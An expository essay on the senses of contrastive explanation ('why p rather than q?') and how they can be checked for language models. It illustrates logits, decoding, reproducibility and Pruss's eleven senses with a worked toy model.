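# Senses of contrastive explanation and which of them can be verified for learned models

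## What a contrastive question asks, and a small model to test answers on

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why p rather than q?", where p is what happened and q is a particular alternative. Philosophers of science developed the idea, and machine learning researchers have borrowed it to explain what trained models do. For example, a language model given the words "Can you stop the dog from" may continue with "barking". We can ask why it produced "barking" rather than "crying", or why it produced "barking" rather than "walking". A good answer to one of these questions can be a poor answer to the other.

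The sentence comes from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), in which Yin and Neubig tested it on GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each input word by how far it raised or lowered the model's output for "barking". When the question is just "why 'barking'?", such scores usually single out the word before the gap, here "from". That answer is correct but not very helpful, because English requires an "-ing" verb after "from", and "crying" and "walking" have that ending too. When they scored the words against a named alternative, "dog" stood out for "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" for "barking" rather than "walking".

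Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* gives an example of the same ambiguity from outside computing. The question why a sample of copper burned green might mean green rather than yellow, burning rather than not burning, or this sample rather than the others, and each reading needs its own answer. Bas van Fraassen concluded that every why-question has a set of alternatives, stated or not. Others, including Michael Strevens, deny that scientific explanation is fundamentally contrastive. This dispute matters less than usual for language models, because a model picks each next word from a fixed list of alternatives. But the list doesn't show which alternative the questioner has in mind.

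### Fact, foil and explanans

The *fact*, p, is what happened, here that the model produced "barking". The *foil*, q, is the alternative that the question contrasts with the fact, such as "crying". The *explanans*, r, is the statement offered as the explanation, such as "the input contains the word 'dog'".

In *Eleven varieties of contrastive explanation*, Pruss (2019) points out in reply to a reader that an explanans is a statement and not a thing. This matters for models because many of the tools meant to explain them produce a row of coloured words or an edited sentence, which someone must then turn into a claim. The same output can often be read as more than one claim, such as "'dog' raised the score of 'barking'" or "without 'dog' the output would have been different". Pruss's general form is that r contrastively explains why p rather than q if r explains why p-and-not-q and also meets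 some further condition, for which he lists eleven candidates. He advises anyone who uses the phrase "contrastive explanation" to say which one they mean.

### How a language model arrives at a word

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Given some text, the model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. The program then selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

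Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with four candidates for the word after "So long and thanks for". The logits 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

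Dividing one of these probabilities by another cancels the sum they share, so the logarithm of the odds between two tokens equals their *logit difference*, the fact's logit minus the foil's. The logit of "all" is 0.3 higher than that of "the", so "all" is e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely.

*Greedy decoding* always takes the token with the highest logit. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to its probability, so it would pick "the" about one time in three. Jurafsky and Martin say that practitioners mostly sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Practitioners usually also divide the logits by a number, the *temperature*, before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The logit difference equals the log odds at temperature 1, which is used for every probability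 below.

A computer draws samples using a deterministic procedure that starts from a number, the *seed*, so the same seed gives the same draws. Hydari and Iqbal note that although the decoder samples, anyone who holds fixed the model, the input, the decoding procedure, the state of the random-number generator and the numerical environment will get the same output again.

### The toy model

GPT-2 has far too many parameters for anyone to check an explanation of it by hand. The model below needs only a pencil. It has three inputs, each 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent: d for "dog", s for "stop" and f for "from". It has three possible outputs, with these logits:

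- barking = 3d + s + 2f
- crying = 1 + s + 2f
- walking = 1.5 + 2d − s + 2f

The coefficients are invented to imitate the pattern in Yin and Neubig's example, not measured in a real model. "Dog" adds 3 to "barking" and 2 to "walking", since dogs do both, and nothing to "crying". "Stop" adds 1 to "barking" and to "crying" and subtracts 1 from "walking", since people seldom want walking to stop. "From" adds 2 to everything.

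With all three words present, the logits for barking, crying and walking are 6, 4 and 4.5, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.736, 0.100 and 0.164. The table lists the results in the same order for each combination of "dog" and "stop", with "from" always present.

| "dog" (d) | "stop" (s) | Logits | Probabilities | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6, 4, 4.5 | 0.736, 0.100, 0.164 | barking |
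| 0 | 1 | 3, 4, 2.5 | 0.231, 0.629, 0.140 | crying |
| 1 | 0 | 5, 3, 5.5 | 0.359, 0.049, 0.592 | walking |
| 0 | 0 | 2, 3, 3.5 | 0.122, 0.331, 0.547 | walking |

Taking "from" away lowers every logit by 2 and changes nothing else in the table. Softmax then divides every exponential by the same factor, e², and that factor cancels. So f never matters to the choice, under greedy decoding or sampling. Someone who watched only the logit of "barking" would get a different impression: removing "from" costs it 2 points and removing "stop" costs it 1, so "from" looks like the weightier word. (It would be, if the vocabulary also held "bark" and "from" added nothing to it. The irrelevance of f is a fact about these three outputs.)

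The logit differences make the two contrasts visible:

- barking minus crying = 3d − 1
- barking minus walking = d + 2s − 1.5

On the full input these come to 2 and 1.5, or odds of about 7.4 to 1 and 4.5 to 1. "Stop" has no effect on the comparison with "crying", but it counts twice as much as "dog" in the comparison with "walking".

### Four grades of checking

Verifying a contrastive explanation means checking that the explanans is true and that it has the relation to the fact and foil that the chosen sense of "explains" requires. With models, the first check is often trivial, since anyone can see whether the input contains "dog". Checking the relation is harder, and the ways of doing it fall into four grades that differ in how much one can conclude from them.

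A claim is *proved* if an argument covers every input in a stated range. In the toy model, greedy decoding gives "barking" whenever "dog" and "stop" are both present, whatever the value of f, because both logit differences are then positive and neither contains f. Proofs about real systems also exist, but they tend to have conditions. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a way to run language models on a shared server so that one user's logits are identical to the last bit, whatever other requests the server is handling. The proof goes token by token. If the logits are identical, greedy decoding picks the same token, which leaves the model in the same internal state, so the next logits are identical too. One of its assumptions is that the server carries out every sum in the same order each time, so the proof doesn't apply to servers that don't.

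A claim is *computed* if somebody has calculated it exactly for one case. For example, we can compute that the logit difference between "barking" and "crying" is 2 on the full input. This doesn't establish the difference on other inputs. Without "dog", it is −1, so the foil, "crying", has the higher logit.

An *estimated* claim rests on a sample. Someone who could not see the toy model's logits could run the full input 1,000 times with fresh seeds and count the outputs, expecting "barking" about 736 times, give or take about 14. An estimate is the only option when the range is too large to enumerate and no proof is available, as with every English sentence that contains "dog". The test in *CoRun* (2026), which pursues the same goal as *BlockLock* by another method, also supports an estimated claim. It ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32, with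 the seed fixed at 42 and up to 8 tokens of output per prompt. Every token and every recorded probability matched. That is good evidence, and *CoRun* adds reasons from the system's design, but on the count alone, a fault that affected 9 per cent of prompts would still be missed by all 32 about one time in twenty.

The last grade is *stipulated*, for a claim that nobody can decide without first making a choice that the model leaves open. An example is the claim that the toy model, having sampled "barking" on the full input, would still have produced "barking" without "stop" if the random draw had been the same. One way to sample is to lay the outputs' probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draw a random number in that range, and take the output whose stretch contains it. Suppose the draw is 0.3. If the order is barking, crying, walking, then 0.3 falls on "barking" both with "stop" (0 to 0.736)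 and without it (0 to 0.359). If the order is reversed, 0.3 still falls on "barking" on the full input (0.264 to 1), but it falls on "walking" without "stop" (0 to 0.592). Both orders give every output the same probability on every input, but they lead to different answers about what the model would have produced without "stop".

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that two causal models can predict the same effects for every intervention and still give different answers about what a particular output would have been. They therefore choose a specific procedure, which adds an independent random number to each logit and takes the highest total. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same procedure. The random numbers can then be stored and reused on a changed input, as *Gumbel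 Machine* (2026) does with student essays. Once the procedure is chosen, the counterfactual can be calculated. A working program already uses some such procedure, and one can report what that program would do, but a programmer could replace the procedure without changing the trained model or any of its probabilities.

### Running the case again

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, discusses why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a disease that follows untreated syphilis. He writes that the ideal experiment would compare Smith with the same Smith without the disease. Nobody can do that, so we compare him with Jones. We can come much closer with a model, because setting d to 0 and rerunning the toy model leaves everything except "dog" unchanged. Researchers who have a model's weights can also read all of them or overwrite an internal state halfway through a run, and few other things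 that people try to explain allow this much access.

Lipton had a slightly different experiment in mind. He starts from the effect and asks what would have been different earlier if it had not occurred, whereas a rerun changes the input and observes the output. The toy model is small enough that we can list every input with its output and answer both kinds of question, which nobody can do for a large model. Greedy decoding gives "crying" only when "stop" is present and "dog" is absent, so only one input could have produced it. Two inputs could have produced "walking", one with "dog" and one without.

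Reruns also need care because commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding (temperature 0), which involves no sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to batching. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order may change with the number of requests a server processes together, which the user can't control. The same requests in the same batch do give the same result.

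The differences can be large. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured them in image generators, including Emu3.5, which generates a picture token by token, much as a language model generates a sentence. They used greedy decoding and ran 100 prompts both alone and in batches. No picture was identical in the two settings, although an exact repeat of either setting reproduced every picture.

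Engineers can remove this effect, but doing so slows inference. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites 1,000 identical runs of the language model Qwen3-8B with the Thinking Machines method, and describes exact repetition as a tractable engineering problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5 per cent for that method and about 34 per cent for LMSYS's own. The LMSYS method also accepts a seed for each request, so it covers sampled outputs. People who can use a model only through a company's service usually cannot insist on any of this, so for them "the same model on the same input" is partly an assumption.

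Even perfect reruns would not settle what "explains" means. One proposal might be that the toy model, given the full input and greedy decoding, produced "barking" rather than "crying" because the input contains "stop". Without "stop", the model outputs "walking", so the fact did depend on "stop". But "stop" adds 1 to the logits of both "barking" and "crying", so the odds of "barking" against "crying" are 7.4 to 1 with or without it. Two people who agree about every number in the table can therefore disagree about the proposal. A person who wants something without which the fact would not have occurred can accept it, while a person who wants something that favours the fact over the foil has to reject it.

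## Kinds of contrast and the choice of foil

People use "rather than" for two kinds of comparison. Someone who asks why the toy model produced "barking" rather than "crying" may be comparing its output with another it could have produced on the same input. They may instead be comparing two outputs that both occurred, "barking" for one sentence and "crying" for another, and asking why they differed. These two questions can need different answers and different checks.

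### One case or two

The usual example of a comparison between two cases is the question of why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. Lipton uses it to argue that fact and foil can be compatible, even though "rather than" suggests that they can't. Both men could have had paresis, since Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. Lipton thinks that a contrastive question doesn't assume incompatibility even when the speaker believes that only one of the two things could happen. Someone who asks why Jane rather than Frank won the Philosophy Prize won't withdraw the question on learning that the committee sometimes awards two prizes.

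A contrastive explanation has to do more than explain the fact and add that it excluded the foil. A fact doesn't exclude a compatible foil, as the example of Smith's paresis shows. Lipton points out that this approach also fails for incompatible foils, because it gives the same explanation whatever the foil is. For the toy model, the explanation would be that "barking" had the highest logit and the program picks only one token. This explanation would be the same for "rather than 'crying'" and "rather than 'walking'", although the two contrasts depend on different words.

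Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, objects that Lipton and others treat two kinds of contrast as one. He thinks the paresis question is a pair of questions: why Smith got paresis instead of not getting it, and why Jones didn't get it instead of getting it. He calls such a pair a *contrast of parallels*. The possible outcomes are the same for both men, the actual outcomes differ, and one generalisation ("people with untreated syphilis, and no others, get paresis") answers both questions. But we have to apply it twice, once to each man. To explain why Jones rather than Smith won first prize in an essay competition, we apply "whoever writes the best essay wins" only once.

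Gijsbers and Lipton also disagree about questions like the one about Jane and Frank. Gijsbers holds that a question about a single case implies that fact and foil exclude each other, and that if they don't, a correct answer starts by saying so. If someone asks why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, and he meant to eat both, the answer should say that first. This rule seems sensible for language models. A model produces one token at each position, so "barking" and "crying" exclude each other there, but a longer reply could contain both words.

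Chance complicates the paresis example, because very few people with syphilis develop paresis. One might therefore doubt that syphilis explains why Smith developed it, and still think that syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones did, since Jones could not have developed it. Gijsbers considers both explanations good. For anyone who disagrees, he suggests requiring only that the explanation account for what happened to one man and leave open the possibility of explaining what happened to the other. Under greedy decoding, the toy model has a counterpart to Jones, because it never produces "barking" without "dog". There is no counterpart under sampling, because softmax gives every token some probability, and the model still produces "barking" 23 per cent of the time when the input has "stop" but no "dog".

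Virmajoki (2022), in *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"*, says that comparing two actual cases explains nothing by itself. In his example, a friend bought a house and he didn't, and he is a philosopher while she is not. Their occupations explain the difference only if she would not have bought the house had she been a philosopher. She also has black shoes and he has red ones, but this explains nothing, because she would still have bought the house if her shoes had been red. In his view, the comparison helps us think of possible explanations, and we need the counterfactual to judge them.

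We can test this on the toy model. Under greedy decoding, it produces "barking" when all three words are present and "crying" when only "stop" is present. The inputs differ in both "dog" and "from", so either word could explain the change in output. If we remove only "from" from the full input, the model still produces "barking". If we remove only "dog", it produces "crying". So "dog" explains the change, and "from" is incidental.

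Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, applies the distinction to AI and words the two kinds of question differently. A "rather than" question contrasts the fact with something that did not happen. A "but" question contrasts two things that did happen, such as why a program gave one output for one image but a different output for another. The two cases may involve different inputs, or the same input before and after an update to the model. Miller's formal definitions of an answer build on Lipton's idea of citing a causal difference. He adds that people can also ask why two different cases had the same result. For example, without "stop" the toy model produces "walking" whether or not "dog" is present, and someone might ask why "dog" makes no difference there.

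### Which foils make sense

Not every false statement can serve as a foil. In *Contrastive PSR*, Pruss (2019) considers the statement that the moon is round and he doesn't have an odd number of fingers. We can explain this, since gravity pulled the moon into a ball and he was careful around power tools. But it makes no sense to ask why the moon is round *rather than* his having an odd number of fingers. He concludes that a foil has to be a "relevant alternative" to the fact, and that relevance seems to depend on context. He accepts the principle of sufficient reason (the PSR of his title), on which every contingent truth has an explanation, but this is one reason he doesn't accept a version of it for contrasts.

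Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, proposes that a relevant foil must, roughly, be something one could reasonably have expected in the circumstances that led one to accept the fact. Copernicus's critics asked why the stars appeared fixed rather than shifting over the year, because a moving Earth should have made them appear to shift. Even people who thought the Earth stood still could make sense of the question, since they could see what the rival theory predicted. Nobody has a theory that would lead them to ask why 2 + 2 = 4 rather than London being in Asia. Khalifa's test doesn't require fact and foil to exclude each other, and he accepts the paresis question.

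Miller instead requires the foil to be possible for the system. If it isn't, he thinks we should say so rather than look for a difference between fact and foil. The toy model can't produce "meowing", for example, because that word is not in its vocabulary. Whether a foil is possible can also depend on the decoding method. Suppose we added a fourth word, "sleeping", with a logit of 2f. The logit of "crying" is always at least 1 higher, so greedy decoding would never produce "sleeping", but sampling would produce it on the full input about 1 per cent of the time.

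A foil can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. A user might reasonably expect an image classifier to call a whale a mammal when its only labels are names of species, which makes "mammal" a relevant foil but an impossible one. With language models, it is more common for a foil to be possible but irrelevant, because sampling makes nearly every token possible and few of them are relevant. The logit difference between "barking" and "the" is as easy to calculate as the one between "barking" and "crying", even if nobody has a reason to compare the first pair. We can often prove that a foil is possible, but we have to stipulate its relevance, because that depends on what somebody wants to know.

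### Whether every explanation needs a foil

Philosophers who agree with van Fraassen that every explanation has a foil, stated or not, are called *contrastivists*. Alan Garfinkel was another early contrastivist, and Khalifa describes himself as one. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells Garfinkel's story of Willie Sutton, a bank robber. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading a good life.

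*Non-contrastivists* can reply that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks, and that the priest wanted something more. They also try to analyse "why p rather than q?" without a special notion of contrast. Dennis Temple and John Carroll take it to mean "why p and not q?", which we answer by explaining each part separately. Others point out that people can ask why a flame is green without having another colour in mind. A contrastivist may say that they mean green rather than not green, but Shan notes that this seems meant only to save the theory.

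Gijsbers discusses an example of Lipton's that is a problem for Temple and Carroll. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. Gijsbers thinks non-contrastivists can handle this by adopting Christopher Hitchcock's idea that to explain why p rather than q is to explain p while taking for granted that either p or q happened.

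This idea has an exact meaning for language models. Given that the toy model produced either "barking" or "crying" on the full input, the probability that it produced "barking" is 0.736/0.836, or 0.88. Without "dog" in the input, this probability falls to 0.27. "From" has no effect on it, and would have none even if the vocabulary included words that don't end in "-ing". With that larger vocabulary, "from" would help explain why the model produced an "-ing" word at all, which is like explaining why Lipton went out.

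Lipton also claimed that a contrast can be harder to explain than the fact alone. To explain why Kate rather than Frank won a prize, it isn't enough to say that she wrote a good essay, because hers had to be better than his. Gijsbers replies that if Frank might have written a good essay too, the quality of hers doesn't explain even the fact that she won. I think the logits support Gijsbers. The logit of "barking" is 6 on the full input, but that doesn't explain why greedy decoding chose it, since another token might have had a logit of 7.

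Gijsbers ends by proposing, as a compromise, that a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a full explanation, which would list everything that made a difference to the fact. Nobody can give the full explanation, so all actual explanations are partial, and the remaining dispute is about how to use the word "explanation". The toy model fits this account exactly as far as foils are concerned, because all the contrasts together fix the probability. The probability of "barking" is 1/(1 + e⁻² + e⁻¹·⁵), or 0.736, where 2 and 1.5 are its logit differences from "crying" and "walking". But a full explanation would also have to cover where the coefficients came from, which for a real model means its training data and much else.

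Shan doubts that the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanation is worth keeping on these terms. If nobody can give a full explanation, nobody ever gives a non-contrastive one, and ordinary contrastive explanations involve several contrasts at once.

Pruss's eleven senses of contrastive explanation don't depend on whether contrastivism is true. Pruss (2010) argues in *The PSR, contrastive explanation and "rather than"* that "rather than" signals which explanations the questioner will accept, much as stress does when someone asks why George ate the *banana*, and doesn't introduce a special kind of fact to explain. The further conditions in his eleven senses also limit which explanations the questioner will accept. A contrastivist can accept all of these conditions, but will say that the part common to every sense, "r explains why p-and-not-q", already has an unstated foil.

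### Four kinds of foil for a model

The simplest foil is another token, because one logit difference compares it with the fact. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan and colleagues (2026) first look among the model's ten most likely tokens for one that would have led to a more correct continuation. Changing the foil can reverse the role of an input word without contradiction. When the input contains "dog" but not "stop", the toy model produces "walking". "Dog" favours "walking" over "crying" by 2 points, but "barking" over "walking" by 1. Similarly, Pruss (2022), in *Choices on a spectrum*, notes that someone choosing how long to walk can cite health as the reason for not taking a shorter walk and fatigue as the reason for not taking a longer one.

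Often, though, the foil people care about is an answer that a model could word in many ways. Suppose someone asks a model whether he may bring his dog, and its first token is "No" with probability 0.4, "Yes" with 0.3, "Sure" with 0.2 and "Okay" with 0.1. Greedy decoding gives "No". If the foil is the token "Yes", the log odds of the fact against the foil are 0.29. If the foil is agreement in any wording, its probability is 0.6 and the log odds are −0.41, so the foil was more likely than the fact. A good explanation of why the model refused rather than agreed would then mention that greedy decoding compares single tokens, and that the probability of agreeing was split among three tokens.

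In real answers, the first token doesn't settle what the answer will be. For example, "No problem, bring him along" starts with "No" but expresses agreement. To calculate the probability of agreement exactly, one would multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens in each agreeing reply, then add up the results for all such replies. There are far too many, so in practice one estimates the total by sampling replies and sorting them, which requires deciding whether a reply like "Only in the garden" counts as agreement.

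The foil may instead be the output on another input. The explanation then depends on which input we choose, as in Lipton's example of a famine in India. If we ask why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, we hold fixed the government's lack of food reserves, and the answer is the drought. If we ask why there was a famine in India rather than in other countries with a drought, we hold the drought fixed, and the answer is the lack of reserves. In the toy model, "stop" explains "barking" when we compare the full input with the one that lacks only "stop", which gives "walking". The explanation is "dog" when we compare the full input with the one that lacks only "dog", which gives "crying".

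When the foil is the output of another model on the same input, the explanation cannot be a difference in the input. Suppose we update the toy model by raising the constant in the logit of "crying" from 1 to 3.5. On the full input, the logit of "crying" is now 6.5, which is higher than the 6 for "barking". The explanation is the changed constant, and we can check it by changing the constant back. An update to a large model may alter every parameter, so a useful explanation would more likely be a change in the training data. Checking that could require retraining the model.

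Gijsbers argues that the explanans has a contrast too. Saying that some salt dissolved because it was hexed is misleading, since it suggests a contrast with unhexed salt, which also dissolves. But if a sorcerer's apprentice has mistaken hexed salt for silicon dioxide, "because it's hexed salt" is a good answer to why the lump dissolved. Similarly, "because the input contains 'dog'" could mean "dog" rather than no word, or "dog" rather than "baby". The toy model allows only the first contrast. In a real sentence, deleting "dog" leaves the ungrammatical "Can you stop the from", so deleting the word and replacing it may give different results.

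### When nobody states the foil

Most people who ask why don't name a foil, so whoever answers has to guess it. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people make this guess. They gave 200 people in the United States 15 short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose which of three options someone asking "Why did Sally open the window?" had in mind. Separate groups judged what could happen next (before learning what did), which alternative was closest to what happened, and what could have happened instead.

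The choice of foil correlated most strongly with judgements of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by judgements of closeness (0.62) and of what could happen next (0.58). Judgements of what could happen next did no better than a uniform guess at predicting individual choices. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that learning the outcome changes which alternatives come to mind. In one version of the story, Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning works better than the window. Once people know that Sally acted, the natural foil is Sally turning on the air conditioning. The three kinds of judgement overlapped a great deal, so the study separates them only partly.

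Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, drawing 50 answers per story and task. The foil that each model chose most often matched people's favourite in 12 of the 15 stories for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Picking at random from the three options would match about 5. The models' own judgements of what could have happened instead also predicted their choice of foil poorly. The study covered only five basic scenarios, all about human actions, and supplied the possible foils in advance. Besch and Gerstenberg advise people to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question.

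The same advice applies to questions about a model's output. If no foil is specified, a program that explains the output "barking" might use the token with the second-highest probability as the foil. On the toy model's full input, that token is "walking", which is the wrong foil for a person who expected "crying".

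## Eleven senses with a common core

Pruss drew up his list with debates about free will, quantum mechanics and divine creation in mind. People in these debates often claim that some event has no contrastive explanation, and Pruss points out that this can be true in one sense and false in another. He thinks an undetermined quantum event can have a contrastive explanation in senses 1 to 7, but probably not in sense 8 and normally not in senses 9 to 11.

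All eleven senses require that r explain why p and not q. Sense 1 requires only this, and each of the others adds a condition. The table states the conditions in plain words and keeps Pruss's numbering.

| Sense | Condition added to the core | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – |
| 2 | Given r, p is more probable than q | Probability |
| 3 | r could not explain q in any circumstances | What r could explain |
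| 4 | Had q happened instead of p, r would not have explained it | What r would explain |
| 5 | Had q happened instead, r would not have explained it as well as r in fact explains p | What r would explain |
| 6 | Had q happened instead, neither r nor any other statement with the same grounds would have explained it | What r and its grounds would explain |
| 7 | Had q happened instead, neither r nor any other statement with the same grounds would have explained it as well as r in fact explains p | What r and its grounds would explain |
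| 8 | Given everything that comes before p in the order of explanation, p is more probable than q | Probability |
| 9 | r entails that p is true and q is false | Entailment |
| 10 | r entails that p is true | Entailment |
| 11 | r entails that q is false | Entailment |

One statement *entails* another if the second can't be false while the first is true. The *grounds* of a statement are the facts that make it true. For example, let r be "the probability of 'barking' was at least 0.7". On the toy model's full input, the grounds of r are the three logits, 6, 4 and 4.5, which also make it true that the probability of "crying" was at least 0.09. If the model had sampled "crying", r would not have explained that, but the statement about "crying" might have. So r meets condition 4 and fails condition 6. Pruss credits discussions with Christopher Tomaszewski for showing him that this difference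 is important.

Pruss also assumes that an explanans can't contain the thing it explains. Without this rule, which the philosopher Peter Railton did not accept, we could explain why the model sampled "barking" by saying that it had a probability of 0.736 and that the program drew it. That statement entails that the model produced "barking" and not "crying", but only because it repeats the fact we want to explain. Dropping the rule would make contrastive explanations of chance events possible in all eleven senses, so the list is more useful with the rule.

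### Conditions that contain the word "explain"

Conditions 2, 9, 10 and 11 don't refer to explanation, so two people who disagree about what an explanation is can still agree on whether r entails p, or on whether p is more probable than q given r. Condition 8 is nearly as independent of that disagreement. It refers to an order of explanation, but with a model there is little doubt that the input, the coefficients and the decoding method come before the output. The random draw is harder to place in that order. Condition 8 doesn't include r, so for a given fact and foil, either every explanans meets it or none does.

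Conditions 3 to 7 use the word "explain", so we can't test them until we decide what explaining is. Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) compares several accounts. Explaining an event might mean giving its cause, giving a reason to believe that it happened, making it familiar, or deriving it from laws and particular facts (the *deductive-nomological* account). Lipton prefers the causal account, partly because it distinguishes understanding why something happened from knowing that it did.

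The core also contains the word "explain", so every sense depends on an account of explanation. Suppose a server's log is never wrong and records that the model produced "barking" at a certain position. The log entry entails that the model produced "barking" there and not "crying", so it meets conditions 9, 10 and 11. It is also an excellent reason to believe that the model produced "barking". But the entry is an effect of the output, not a cause of it, so on a causal account it fails the core and is not a contrastive explanation in any sense. Proving that r entails p is therefore only part of verifying an explanation.

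People who accept a causal account can still disagree about which words explain the toy model's output. We might count a word as explaining an output if it raised that output's logit, or only if the model would have produced something else without it. On the full input with greedy decoding, "dog" and "stop" explain "barking" by both standards. "From" explains it by the first standard, because it adds 2 to the logit, but not by the second.

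### Which senses imply which

Every sense implies sense 1, because they all contain the core. Several of the other implications form a chain from condition 11 to condition 5. If r entails that q is false, then r and q can't both be true. One statement can explain another only if both are true, so r could not explain q in any circumstances (condition 3). It follows that r would not have explained q if q had happened instead of p (condition 4). And if r would not have explained q at all, it would not have explained q as well as it explains p (condition 5). This last step assumes that r explains p, and not just the combination "p and not q".

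The next table lists the main implications, with the assumptions each one needs.

| An explanans that meets | also meets | assuming that |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 and 11, which together imply 9 | nothing further |
| 10 | 11 | p and q can't both be true |
| 11 | 3 | both an explanans and what it explains must be true |
| 3 | 4 | nothing further |
| 4 | 5 | r explains p |
| 6 | 4 | nothing further |
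| 6 | 7 | r explains p |
| 7 | 5 | nothing further |
| 11 | 6 | grounds guarantee the truth of what they support, and must still hold if it is to explain q |
| 9, 10 or 11 | 2 | "p and not q" has a probability above zero given r |
| 9, 10 or 11 | 8 | r comes before p in the order of explanation, and "p and not q" has a probability above zero given everything that does |

The step from 11 to 6 works because any statement with r's grounds could explain q only if those grounds still held, in which case r would be true and q false.

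Most of the implications don't hold in reverse. Under greedy decoding, the toy model never produces "crying" when the input contains "dog", but it produces "walking" if "stop" is missing. So the presence of "dog", together with a description of the model, meets condition 11 with "crying" as the foil but doesn't meet condition 10. With "walking" as the foil, "dog" meets condition 5 because it adds 3 to the logit of "barking" and only 2 to that of "walking". If explaining an output means raising its logit, "dog" fails condition 4, because it would have explained "walking" too.

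Condition 4 doesn't imply condition 2. Untreated syphilis would not explain why someone stayed free of paresis, so it meets condition 4 as an explanation of why Smith developed paresis rather than staying free of it. It fails condition 2 because most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. But conditions 2 and 5 are hard to tell apart if we measure how well r explains an outcome by the probability r gives it.

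Condition 2 does not imply condition 8 either. Suppose that half of the inputs with "dog" also have "stop", and that the model samples its output. Given only that the input contains "dog", the probability of "barking" is 0.55 and that of "walking" is 0.38, so "dog" meets condition 2. But if the input has "dog" and no "stop", the probabilities are 0.359 for "barking" and 0.592 for "walking". If the model samples "barking" on that input, "dog" still meets condition 2, but condition 8 fails unless we count the random draw among the things that come before the output.

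### Sense 1 and the exclusion model

Sense 1 is close to Dennis Temple's view that "why p rather than q?" means "why p and not q?" Before the contrastivists, philosophers of science such as Carl Hempel assumed that "why p?" is about p alone. In *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988), Temple argued that this approach and the contrastivists', properly understood, should give equivalent readings.

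If p and q exclude each other, explaining p seems to be enough to explain "not q" as well. Lipton calls this approach the *exclusion model*, citing Temple's paper, and rejects it because it gives the same explanation whatever the foil is.

He illustrates the objection with a race that Johnson won at high altitude, where Johnson runs especially well and Christie doesn't. The altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won, but it doesn't explain why Johnson rather than Williams won if Williams is also a high-altitude specialist. Similarly, if Johnson took steroids, this explains why he beat a runner who didn't, but not why he beat one who did. Yet on the exclusion model, anything that explains Johnson's victory explains equally well why he won rather than Christie and why he won rather than Williams, because his victory ruled out a victory for either of them.

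In the toy model, "stop" has the same role as the altitude in the race, since it favours "barking" over "walking" but not over "crying".

Shan traces the problem to logic. When p excludes q, "p and not q" is logically equivalent to p, so explaining one seems the same as explaining the other. Donald Trump's Electoral College majority explains why he became president in 2016, and we might accept that it also explains why he became president and Hillary Clinton didn't. But it won't satisfy someone who asks why Trump rather than Clinton became president, because that person wants to know why Trump won the majority.

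Sense 1 does better than the exclusion model when fact and foil are compatible, as in the paresis example. It requires a statement that explains both Smith's illness and Jones's lack of it. "Smith had untreated syphilis" meets this requirement once we add "and Jones didn't". The problem in the runners example therefore affects sense 1 only when fact and foil are incompatible. They are incompatible in every question about why a model produced one token rather than another at a given position.

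### What a defender of sense 1 can reply

One reply is that the altitude does explain why Johnson rather than Williams won, but that saying so is unhelpful. A 2012 book chapter, also called *Contrastive Explanation*, reports that many authors think a contrast affects the truth of an explanation, "or at least the felicity". Its example is that Adam ate the apple because he was hungry, which can sound true if the foil is giving the apple back to Eve and false if the foil is eating the pear. A defender of sense 1 would say that the explanation is true with either foil but misleading with the second.

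This reply fits Pruss's view that "rather than" limits which answers the questioner will accept. Someone who shares that view can treat sense 1 as the condition for a true explanation and the other ten as descriptions of what different questioners want.

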